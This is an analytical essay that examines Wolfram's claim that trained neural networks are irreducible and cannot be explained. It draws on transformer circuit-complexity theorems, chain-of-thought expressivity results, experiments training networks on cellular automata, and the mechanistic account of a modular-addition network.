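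His search normally does not find this solution, probably because so few arrays work this way. The black cell's column and the columns on either side must have the right rule at all 50 updates, which makes 150 positions. The rest of the grid doesn't matter, because a white cell with white neighbours stays white under both rules. An array filled by coin tosses therefore has one chance in 2^150 of working this way. This is not the search's actual chance of success, because it makes random changes to an array rather than drawing whole arrays at random, but it does show that the solution is very rare. If most of the other solutions are messy, an unbiased search will usually end in a messy one. This is probably the essay's best support for the step from statement 2 to statement 3, although it supports only the claim that the solutions are messy, not that they are irreducible.

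The same example counts against the trade-off between readability and power, because the hand-built array does the job as well as any of the trained ones. Wolfram built this array for rule 30's update directly from the formula p + q + r + qr, with And for the product and Xor for the sums. A reader can follow it, but it is considerably larger than the smallest arrays and larger than the ones his search found. He sees the same in other systems, such as sorting networks, where the constructed designs are regular and the smallest ones look random. These examples show a trade-off between readability and size. To show a trade-off between readability and power, he would have had to require understandable solutions and measure how much worse they performed, and the essay contains no such experiment.

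The messiness also depends on how the search works. Wolfram's procedure does not favor simpler arrays, and it keeps changes that make no difference, so these accumulate. One run, which aimed for a lifetime of 30 in an And/Xor array, kept 780 of the 1,705 changes it tried, though changes only occasionally affected the lifetime. Much of the finished array's random appearance may therefore have nothing to do with how it works. Wolfram also mapped, for each position, whether switching its rule would alter the result. Interpretability researchers use this kind of intervention to test explanations, but he used the maps to improve the search and did not try to explain the arrays with them.

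The solutions also changed when he changed the search method. For the lifetime problem, he started from an array with the same rule everywhere and made the most helpful change at each step, which produced a very "mechanical" solution. On the numerical function, the same method quickly got stuck from almost any starting point, so it does not work in general.

In practice, training often includes some pressure towards simplicity. One common technique, weight decay, slightly reduces the size of every weight at each step, so a weight that contributes nothing shrinks towards zero. Small weights don't guarantee an intelligible network, but researchers have found a clear mechanism in some small networks trained this way.

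### How the goal changes the result

Wolfram's November 2025 essay on biology, *What's Special about Life?*, contains the strongest qualification of the 2024 argument. He again changed the rules of cellular automata at random, one entry at a time, and kept the changes that didn't make the result worse, but this time he tried many goals.

One goal was a row with three equal blocks of red, blue and yellow after 50 steps. In the run he describes in most detail, complicated behaviour appeared early and then shrank, and after about 4,000 attempted changes the solution was almost completely simple. He also measured the patterns' complexity by compressing them with a standard program. On average, the compressed size rose and then fell as the search approached its goal. In the end it was much smaller than for nearly all randomly chosen rules, apart from very simple ones.

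Another goal was for four colours to occur equally often after 50 steps. A few solutions kept the colours equal throughout, while others had them equal at step 50 but not just before or after. Changing a single cell typically ruined these solutions. Wolfram then altered cells during the search and kept a new rule only if it still worked with those alterations. The exact solutions from this search were often simple. In his words, requiring a solution to be both robust and exact "forces out" irreducibility.

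He also returned to the goal of living for exactly 50 steps, now with a single four-colour rule instead of a rule array. Most of the solutions still had no obvious mechanism, which he says is presumably because the goal is not stringent enough to eliminate irreducibility. The lead example of the 2024 essay therefore used a goal that, by his later account, does not eliminate irreducibility.

The experiments show that statement 3 doesn't follow from statements 1 and 2 alone, because what a search finds also depends on the goal, how strictly the search enforces it and how long the search runs. They don't show that neural networks are intelligible. Wolfram does not apply the result to neural networks, and many of his evolved automata still combine patches of mechanism with patches of apparent irreducibility. He also limits the result to computationally simple goals and searches that run long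 enough. Predicting the next word of human writing is not obviously a simple goal, and no language model does it without error.

### From a hundred weights to billions

Wolfram extends his argument from small arrays to large networks by pointing out that many different systems can learn. He takes this as a sign that a system's details matter little, as the Principle of Computational Equivalence would lead him to expect. But one system can be harder to understand than another that is just as able to learn the same task.

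The tasks also differ. A lifetime of 50 steps gives a system very little structure to pick up. Text and images have many regularities, such as grammar or the edges of objects, and a large network may do well by developing parts that track them. Wolfram's comparison with gases also suggests that size could make a network easier to explain, since he expects some reducible features to become more obvious as the number of components grows. But a larger network also has more to explain, and experiments on small arrays can't show which effect is stronger.

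Wolfram's later remarks both qualify and support the argument. In the 2025 essay on bigger brains, he describes what brains and networks do as "distinctly weaker than 'general computation'". Their number of neurons is fixed, and the loop of step-by-step generation is limited. He still says the irreducible computation inside them matters. When Wolfram Media (2025) reissued the 2024 essay as a book, it advertised an account of "why some successes resist explanation", a milder claim than statement 4.

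Wolfram returns to the strong version in his July 2026 essay. He argues that training puts together "lumps of irreducible computation" and that "with overwhelming probability" the result is not an understandable mechanism, so a network can always do something unexpected. He reports no new experiments on networks. His evidence again comes from very small programs, including a four-state Turing machine that correctly adds 1 to every number up to 62 but turns 63 into 72.

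The description "it adds 1" fits the first 63 cases, counting from 0, and then fails, which is a fair warning about explanations based only on outputs. The failure is weaker evidence that no mechanism exists, because Wolfram himself found the cause of the failures in a similar case by looking inside the machine. That three-state machine goes wrong at 7, 15, 23 and every eighth number after that. These numbers end in 111 in binary, and for them the machine's head makes a few extra moves on its way back and writes wrong digits.

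### The argument in AI policy

Soon after the 2024 essay appeared, the policy writer Dean Ball used it in "On AI Black Boxes", a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He was responding to a US Senate policy roadmap, which suggested that opaque AI systems may be unacceptable where the law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. The roadmap also encouraged committees to consider explainability requirements for high-risk uses.

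Ball answers that neural networks are emergent orders, organised systems that nobody designed. He takes the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who applied it to markets. Ball writes that emergent orders arise from a long search for what works and are almost always inscrutable, which he also calls computationally irreducible. He quotes Wolfram's conclusion and infers that regulations based on an expectation of perfect explainability "are unlikely to age well". But he expects engineers to make networks fairly, perhaps very, predictable.

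Ball counts crystals among the emergent orders, but a crystal repeats the same small arrangement of atoms, so it has a very short description. The absence of a designer therefore doesn't make a system irreducible. He also defines irreducibility as a limit on prediction, but then forecasts networks that are very predictable and not fully explainable, which is nearly the opposite of what that definition suggests. His other main piece of evidence is a remark by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, that many features may be too rare for researchers to detect. Such rarity would limit what researchers can find whether or not the network is irreducible.

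A much weaker argument than Wolfram's would support Ball's policy conclusion. A law that required a perfect explanation of every network would fail if any part of a network stayed unexplained, for any reason. But the Senate passage he quotes doesn't require perfect explanations, and it lists transparency and testing alongside explainability. An official may only need to know which facts about an applicant led a system to refuse a loan. In Wolfram's terms, she needs one pocket of reducibility, and irreducible processes elsewhere in the network wouldn't rule it out.

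## Is a trained network's computation irreducible in the formal sense?

Whether a language model's computation can be irreducible depends on whether its input or its output is growing. A longer input makes a forward pass do more work but doesn't add layers, so the pass has no long chain of steps for a shortcut to skip. Generating more tokens does lengthen the chain, so the computation could then be irreducible.

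### A single forward pass

A transformer turns every token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through its layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, called attention, gives each position in the text a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on what those positions contain. The second, a small network of ordinary units, processes each position separately. All positions go through a layer at the same time, so a text of ten thousand tokens passes through the same number of layers as a text of ten.

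Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of irreducibility concerns what happens as the number of states grows. In a neural network, the natural candidates for these states are the network's activity after each layer. A network with 100 layers has at most 100 of them, and that number can't grow, so the definition doesn't apply.

The total arithmetic grows roughly with the square of the text's length because attention compares every pair of positions. There may be no way to get the same output with much less arithmetic, but that would be a poor reason to expect the forward pass to be inexplicable. Sorting a list by comparing its items also takes work that provably grows faster than the list, and textbooks explain sorting methods in a page.

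*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) turns the observation about layers into a theorem. It assumes that every number inside the transformer has at most about log n bits when the input has n tokens, which it calls log precision, and proves that such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰.

TC⁰ is defined using logic circuits, which are made of gates that each take in 0s and 1s and output a single 0 or 1. These are different from the circuits studied in interpretability. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least (or at most) some fixed number of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A problem is in TC⁰ if, for each input length n, some circuit solves it, where the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n and the depth stays below a fixed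 limit. Merrill and Sabharwal also require that a single program using very little memory can write out the circuit for any n.

Their proof relies on how few values a short number can have. With 1,024 tokens and ten-bit numbers, for example, each number has 1,024 possible values, so a table of the results for every pair of numbers needs only about a million entries. A circuit of depth 3 can look up the answer in that table. Attention also has to add up n numbers, which threshold gates can do in a fixed depth. The whole circuit has depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d, where d is the number of layers and a is the depth of the part that adds, so its depth does not depend on the length of the text.

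The limit seems to hold under other assumptions too. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) arrives at the same class while allowing far more precision than any practical network has, and according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about a single pass put it inside TC⁰. Practical networks use a fixed number of bits, which is even more restrictive. Li, Liu and colleagues prove in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that with a fixed number of bits and rounding after every addition, a pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class without threshold gates. Circuits in AC⁰ cannot even tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

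Predicting rule 110 is a P-complete problem. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n. Most computer scientists believe that P is larger than L, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no P-complete problem is in L, so none is in TC⁰. The theorem then implies that no fixed log-precision transformer can predict rule 110 in a single pass for every starting row and arbitrarily many steps.

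Merrill and Sabharwal stress that such limits apply only when n is large enough. A network with enough layers can run an automaton for a limited number of steps by using a few layers for each step. The limits also concern exact answers for all inputs, so a network could still be right on most inputs.

This rules out one reading of Wolfram's argument. A forward pass has too few sequential steps to contain a million-step process like the history of rule 30. Nobody can follow even 100 rounds of arithmetic on thousands of numbers at a time, but the obstacle there is the size of the computation rather than the lack of a shortcut through it.

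### Many steps in few layers

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a few layers can often compute the result of many sequential steps. A fixed number of layers is therefore much less limiting than it would be if each layer could perform only one step.

Their simplest example is parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The obvious method reads the string from left to right and keeps one bit of memory, which it flips at every 1. For 1,024 bits this takes 1,024 steps, each of which needs the result of the step before. Another method splits the string into 512 pairs and writes a 1 for each pair with an odd number of 1s and a 0 for each of the others. The resulting 512 bits form 256 pairs, and so on. Because 2^10 = 1,024, one bit is left after 10 rounds, which is the answer. This method never computes most of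 the first method's running totals.

Both methods do about the same number of operations, since the pairwise method combines two bits 1,023 times. The pairwise method finishes sooner only because the operations within a round don't depend on one another, so a computer can do them at once. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input, while the width of the layers stays within reasonable bounds. This is weaker than a predictive shortcut, which reduces the total computation, but it is the kind of saving that matters for a network with a fixed number of layers.

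The pairwise method works for any machine that reads symbols one at a time and has a fixed number of states. A lamp with the commands on, off and toggle is one example. Each command has a table that gives the lamp's new state for each old state, and the tables for two successive commands combine into one. "Toggle, then on" always leaves the lamp on, and "toggle, then toggle" changes nothing. A network can therefore combine a long list of commands in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, without computing the lamp's state along the way. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this for every such machine, with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

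For many machines the number of layers need not grow at all. For parity, a single attention layer can find what fraction of the bits are 1s, and the units after it can convert that fraction into "odd" or "even". The general theorem uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem from algebra, which breaks a machine down into simpler ones, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. If the parts are only counters that wrap round, like a clock, and memory cells that an input can reset, a constant number of layers is enough. Two layers are enough for a marker that moves left and right along a line with a wall at each end, however long the line is. An exception is a machine that tracks the order of five objects while they are shuffled arbitrarily. Liu and colleagues prove that no constant number of layers can handle such machines on inputs of every length unless TC⁰ equals a class called NC¹, which most experts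 doubt.

The same construction fails for rule 30 because there are too many states. A lamp's table has two entries, but a row of 100 cells has 2^100 possible states, so a table listing where each one goes would be too large to build. Tables for single cells, like the one that jumps ten rows at a time, are smaller but also grow quickly. Jumping twenty rows takes 2^41 entries, about two trillion. Rule 90 doesn't need such a table because it only adds, so a short list of cells is enough.

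Liu and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training finds such shortcuts. They trained transformers with between 1 and 16 layers on 19 different machines, using random strings of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings. Training was unstable, though, and accuracy sometimes fell after rising. In the network for the marker on a line, some attention patterns picked out the most recent contact with a wall, as in the theoretical construction. They don't claim that the networks generally found the constructions from their proofs, and report that they could interpret only a few simple models.

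The learned shortcuts were brittle. The training strings for parity had about as many 1s as 0s, and accuracy dropped when the test strings had a different proportion. It also dropped sharply for strings longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a memory, kept perfect accuracy in both tests. So did transformers trained to write down each intermediate state and to give more weight to recent tokens.

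A likely reason is that the transformer counts the 1s and then looks up whether that count is odd, which goes wrong for counts it has rarely or never seen. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy did depend on the count, as this explanation predicts. The case is useful for interpretability because "it flips a bit at every 1" would describe the network's outputs almost perfectly on ordinary strings but give the wrong mechanism. "It counts and then looks up the answer" is just as short and also accounts for the errors.

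### Step-by-step generation

The limit on sequential steps disappears once a network can read its own output. A model does this when it writes out intermediate results before answering, which is called a *chain of thought*. Each new token goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can build on the result of the last one.

How much this adds depends on how many tokens the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, relate the number of tokens to the standard complexity classes. For an input of n tokens, and with some small changes to the usual transformer design for the positive results, they find:

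| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most L |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, and at most problems that take roughly n² steps |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly P |

The last row means the loop can do anything an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time, including predicting rule 110. The proof shows how to choose a transformer's weights so that t tokens carry out t steps of any given Turing machine. With no limit on the number of tokens, such a loop can act as a general-purpose computer.

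Li and colleagues prove a similar result with logic circuits of any depth. Each token gives the output of one gate, which later tokens can use, so a circuit with T gates takes about T tokens. They also show that a very short chain adds little because a shallow circuit can check every possible chain. If a model writes only log n tokens, each 0 or 1, there are only n possible chains, and the circuit can check them all at once and pick the one consistent with the network's choices. With n tokens there are 2^n chains, which is too many to check this way.

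Their account also fits an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots instead of its intermediate steps and did no better than when it answered immediately. The dots gave it more passes but carried no intermediate results from one pass to the next.

Li and colleagues trained small transformers on problems that seem to require sequential work, such as combining a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy on that problem was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. With a chain of thought, networks with few layers solved it. To check whether the extra information in the chain-of-thought examples explained the improvement, they trained a third group of networks to predict the same intermediate results without being able to read them back in. On the problems that are hard to do in parallel, this group did worse than the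 networks with a chain of thought, especially when the networks had few layers.

Another of their problems was to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number p. Even a single-layer network could do this with a chain of thought, while networks without a chain of thought did poorly. The problem has a predictive shortcut, although it looks irreducible because each squaring needs the result of the last. If p does not divide the starting number, the remainders of its powers repeat every p − 1 powers. For example, squaring 3 100 times with p = 7 means finding the remainder of 3 raised to the power 2^100. The remainders repeat every 6 powers, and 2^100 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 6, so the answer is the remainder of 3^4 = 81, which is 4. Cryptographers who rely on repeated squaring prevent this shortcut by dividing by a product of two secret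 primes, and Li and colleagues note that their version doesn't exactly meet the conditions under which experts believe the problem is hard. Their networks' failures therefore show only that training did not find the shortcut.

The general limits on prediction apply to the loop. Since a suitable transformer can run any Turing machine, a method that gave the outcome of t tokens in far fewer than t steps, for every input, would contradict the time hierarchy theorem. As with rule 110, smaller savings remain possible. For example, writing t tokens takes on the order of t² operations, because each token attends to all the earlier ones, while the Turing machine that the transformer imitates takes only t steps. These transformers also have hand-picked weights. A trained model need not compute anything so intricate, and one that repeats the same sentence forever is easy to predict.

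A trained model can nevertheless take on the irreducibility of its task. Suppose a user asks a model to write out rule 30 row by row and the model makes no mistakes. A quick way to predict the millionth row the model writes would also be a quick way to compute that row of rule 30, and nobody has found one. Similarly, an agent, which is a language model that works on a long task by running programs and reading the results, can start a simulation whose outcome nobody can work out faster than by running it, and then base its next decision on that outcome.

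For long reasoning and agent runs, irreducibility would mean that a developer could not always learn how a run ends without letting it finish. Tests on short runs would not settle what happens in long ones, and someone monitoring an agent would have to follow the run as it happens instead of working out its last action in advance. Runs are also hard to predict for reasons unrelated to irreducibility. The program that picks each token usually does so partly at random, and an agent's environment can change while it works. If a run were irreducible, a forecaster who knew the random choices and the environment exactly might still have to carry out the whole computation to predict the result.

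None of this makes the individual steps harder to explain. The same weights produce every token, so an explanation of how a forward pass works would apply to the first token and the millionth, just as the eight entries of rule 30 apply to every row. The tokens also record some intermediate results, although the text may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Future designs may not produce that record. *Looped* transformers pass their internal activity through the same layers several times before producing a token, which adds sequential steps without writing anything down. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), earlier work has shown that looped transformers can perform any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. If the number of loops can grow, the argument about a fixed number of layers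 no longer applies to a single pass.

### Networks trained on cellular automata

The theorems describe what transformers could compute with the best possible weights. Researchers have also trained networks on cellular automata, and the networks often failed. Most of these failures have simpler causes than irreducibility.

*It's Hard for Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* (Springer and Kenyon, 2020) tests neural networks on a two-dimensional cellular automaton. In the Game of Life, a live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Springer and Kenyon chose weights by hand for a network that computes n steps with 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 weights. They then trained networks of the same shape from random starting weights. Only about 5% learned a single step perfectly, and none learned two or more. To succeed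 more than half the time, the networks had to be about three times as wide for one step and four times as wide for two. For three steps or more, even 24 times the minimal width was not enough.

In a single step of the Game of Life, each cell's next state depends on only nine cells, so irreducibility can't be why the step was hard to learn. Ahmed and Davis (2026) give a better explanation in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*. Springer and Kenyon's units used a common nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero. The game's rule requires a function that rises and then falls, because a cell dies with too few or too many live neighbours. When Ahmed and Davis built the minimal network with units that compute a quadratic with adjustable coefficients, it learned the rule in all 128 training runs. It had 34 trainable numbers, or 29 with some weights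 fixed. In a separate test of 16 runs, the minimal network with the usual units never learned the rule.

Ahmed and Davis studied only a single step of the Game of Life. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) reports that minimal networks never learned to predict three or more steps and attributes this to the game's unpredictability. But a cell's state after three steps depends on only 49 cells of the starting grid, and Springer and Kenyon's hand-picked weights solve the problem perfectly, so the networks failed because training did not find weights that work.

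Network design made a similar difference in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026). On its test with unseen worlds, a standard transformer with 6.58 million weights scored 52.7, while one whose design made it easy to combine neighbouring cells scored 100 with about 2,600.

Experiments in which a network must predict several steps at once come closer to testing irreducibility. *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (Burtsev, 2024) tested a four-layer transformer on rows of 20 cells, using rules in which each cell's next state depends on itself and the two cells on either side. There are about 4.3 billion such rules, and those used for testing did not occur in the training data. The transformer saw ten successive rows and had to predict a later one. It got 96% of the cells right when predicting the next row, but only 80% when trained to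 predict two rows ahead, and less than 75% for rows further ahead.

One possible cause was that the model had to infer the rule as well as apply it, so Burtsev gave it the rule. It then predicted the next two rows almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the third and fourth was again about 75%. He also varied the number of layers in a model that predicted four rows at once. It needed 2 layers to predict the first row accurately, 4 for the second, 7 for the third and 10 for the fourth. The models did better when they produced one row at a time and read each row back in.

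We would expect this if the transformer applies the rule step by step inside its layers, though accuracy figures alone can't establish that. It also fits the theory, since the known shortcut is impractical here. Liu and colleagues' pairwise method would need far fewer layers for a long run, but its tables would be enormous because a row of 20 cells has about a million states. And no method that skips steps is likely to work for billions of different rules.

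In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram gave a network a harder version of this task. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 weights, and it had to predict the next 64 steps of a cellular automaton from the previous 64, all at once. After training on 32 million examples, it was usually right where the pattern was simple. Where the pattern was complicated, it was often roughly right but wrong in the details. More training helped, but Wolfram thought the network would probably not get much better, though he didn't rule out sudden improvements. At the rate Burtsev observed, predicting 64 steps one after another would take well over a hundred layers. The two designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but Wolfram's network probably had too few layers to work step by step and could succeed only by finding a shortcut.

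### Hard to learn is not the same as irreducible

In other experiments, how difficult an automaton was for networks did not correspond to its irreducibility. In *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations*, Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) trained image-recognition networks to distinguish pictures made by a given automaton from pictures with the same pixels in a random order. The networks learned to recognise rule 30 almost perfectly. This is not surprising, because one can check whether a picture obeys rule 30 by looking at a few cells at a time, without predicting anything.

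The networks did fail when the automata had more colours and larger neighbourhoods. Their performance fell steeply once the rule's table had more than a certain number of entries. A larger table makes a rule longer to describe but no slower to run, so the networks in this experiment failed because of the length of the rule's description.

In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning to predict complicated automata prepares a network for other tasks. They trained networks with the GPT-2 language-model design, each on a single elementary rule, to predict the row one or five steps ahead. They then retrained only the first and last layers on visual puzzles or chess moves. Networks trained on rules with complicated patterns generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves better than those trained on rules with uniform or repetitive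 patterns.

Some rules with chaotic patterns did badly, among them rules 105, 146 and 150. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these may be too random to predict. But two of them can be predicted without simulating every step. Rule 150 has a shortcut, as rule 90 does, and so does rule 105, which is rule 150 with every output reversed. The experiment's measure of complexity, like Wolfram's pictures, reflects only how irregular a pattern looks.

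The experiment also gives some support to Wolfram's claim that training need not find the simplest solution. A network could predict the next row from the current one by learning the rule's eight entries, but the networks trained on complicated rules paid considerable attention to the ten most recent rows. Attention to a row doesn't prove that a network uses it, but it suggests that at least some of these networks were not relying on the eight entries alone.

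### Wolfram's concession

Wolfram concludes from his own experiment that machine learning typically gets things roughly right without "nailing the details." He thinks AI can be good at finding pockets of reducibility, but that neural networks don't do well on questions that require irreducible computation, at least without tools that do the computing for them.

This is in tension with the claim that trained networks work by irreducible computation, but does not contradict it. Rule 30 may be irreducible, but that doesn't make it useful for computing the digits of π. A network's computation could likewise be irreducible without helping it predict another irreducible process. Wolfram's trained arrays are meant to be examples of this, since they produce simple results by means he could not explain.

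If networks do well mainly where a task has regularities, then a network's success at writing grammatical English is evidence that it has captured regularities of English. A description of those regularities is a partial account of what the network does, but it may not explain how, because a simple pattern can have a complicated cause. To show that the mechanism has no simple description, Wolfram would need evidence about the mechanism itself, not just the difficulty of the task or the number of steps.

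### Shallow computations with no short description

The reply from circuit complexity also has a serious limit, because it concerns only the number of sequential steps and not how much a network contains. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof converts a transformer into a logic circuit of fixed depth, and they suggest that such circuits are a good language for describing mechanisms that researchers extract from transformers. But the conversion replaces many of the network's operations with large lookup tables, so it doesn't give a shorter description of the network.

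A network with a single hidden layer can be as hard to summarise as any object of its size. Suppose the input is 30 bits, so there are 2^30 possible inputs, a little over a billion. The hidden layer has one unit for each possible input, and each unit is above zero only when its input occurs. An output unit adds up the hidden units, each multiplied by a weight of 0 or 1. If coin tosses decide those weights, the network is almost certainly incompressible, like any long record of tosses. It is not irreducible in any sense, since it computes its answer in two steps. But the only explanation for why it answers 1 to a particular input is that the coin toss for that input's weight came up 1.

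Now suppose each of the same billion weights is set to 1 if its input has an odd number of 1s and to 0 otherwise. The network has the same number of layers, units and weights as before and takes the same time to run, but "it computes parity" now describes all its answers. Training on text is nothing like tossing coins, but its objective isn't as simple as parity either. Where a real network falls between these two cases depends on its particular weights, so no theorem about depth can establish it.

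## Has any trained network been explained completely?

The most nearly complete explanation is of a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. This means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) worked out the algorithm this network had learned and confirmed it by intervening on the network's parts. The account is very good but approximate. Other researchers have since found different algorithms in networks trained on the same task, and a stricter test of explanations has shown how much even a good one can leave out.

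### Addition on a circle

The network has a single layer and about 226,000 weights. It receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and an equals sign, scores each of the 113 possible answers, and outputs the one with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly too.

The algorithm places numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. If the circle has 113 equal steps and the number a sits a steps from the start, then moving b steps further leads to the position of a + b. Passing the start subtracts 113. Consecutive numbers can also be spaced k steps apart, which puts a at the angle 2πka/113. The number k is called the frequency.

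The network works with the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle. Write w for 2πk/113. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity compares the sum with a possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

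The result is the score for c at frequency k. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, only the right answer is a whole number of turns away from the sum, so it scores 1 and every other answer scores less.

The same method works modulo 7, where 5 + 4 = 2. With k = 1, each step is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. The identities give a cosine of 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223 and a sine of 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975 for the sum, which are the coordinates of 2. The scores are:

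| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

At k = 1, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answers, 1 and 3. At k = 2, the next-best answers are 5 and 6. No wrong answer scores high at both frequencies, so adding the scores increases the lead to 1.6.

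Modulo 113, the points on the circle are much closer together. At k = 1, the answers on either side of the right one score cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.9985, so the right answer leads by only about 0.0015. Every other frequency gives the same small lead, but over different answers. At k = 14, for instance, the answers that are off by 8 score closest to the right one, because 14 × 8 = 112 steps, one short of a full turn.

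A lead of x makes one answer e^x times as probable as another. With a lead this small, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its cosines by about 3,000 to make the right answer 100 times as probable as the next most probable answer. That would take large weights, which weight decay discourages.

The trained network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 16, score about 2.59. The right answer then leads by 2.41, more than a thousand times its lead with one frequency. An answer that is off by 16 is close to the right one on the circles for 14, 35 and 42, but more than a third of the way round from it on the circle for 52.

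The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, prove that a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for the right answer to score reasonably far above the others. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by a tenth of its own score. In networks they trained on many different moduli, the number of learned frequencies grew roughly as the theory predicts.

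A table of the network's answers would have 12,769 entries. The algorithm replaces it with five whole numbers, their relative strengths and three identities. Being shorter than the table does not show that the algorithm is the network's mechanism, since "it adds modulo 113" describes the same answers even more briefly. The algorithm's extra length is justified only if the network contains these circles and uses them.

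### Removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies throughout the network using the Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a pattern contains. The lists of numbers that represent the inputs contain substantial amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of those. The weights that turn the 512 hidden units into scores reduce almost entirely to ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along the ten corresponding directions, the hidden units' activity follows the cosines and sines of w(a + b), as expected from the identities. The fit accounts for 93% to 98% of the variance in that activity.

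A network can contain a pattern without using it, so the researchers also used ablation, which means removing or replacing parts of the network, and measured the loss.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas in one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden units' activity | 0.00000012 |
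| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten directions makes this network worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

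The loss fell when the researchers kept only the parts of the computation that their explanation covers, so the rest was making the answers slightly worse on average. This is strong evidence against the idea that the visible circles are a by-product and that some unreadable process produces the answers.

The account still has gaps. The five-frequency formula leaves 5% of the variance in the scores unexplained, and a simple formula in one frequency does not fit 79 of the hidden units well. The identities also require multiplication, which a single hidden unit cannot do. Yip and colleagues later studied how networks trained on modular addition do this. According to *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), Yip's group found that the units together approximate an integral, much as adding up narrow strips approximates the area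 under a curve.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the result as strong evidence that the network performs "a completely understandable algorithm". The phrase fairly describes the algorithm, but the network only approximates it, and nobody has a similarly short account of all the deviations.

### The clock and the pizza

Other networks solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed to give every position the same weight. A typical network with ordinary attention learned the method described above, which they call the Clock, while a typical one with fixed attention learned another method, the Pizza. Both networks got every sum right.

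The Pizza method uses the midpoint between the two input positions. On an ordinary clock face, 10 + 2 and 11 + 1 both make 12, and both midpoints lie on the line from the centre to 12. The pairs 8 + 4 and 7 + 5 also make 12, and their midpoints lie on the same line extended past the centre towards 6. The line therefore identifies the answer, as long as the network treats its two halves alike. This requires an absolute value rather than a multiplication, and units that replace negative values with zero can easily compute absolute values.

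The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 12 and the second to 8. A network can reduce this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

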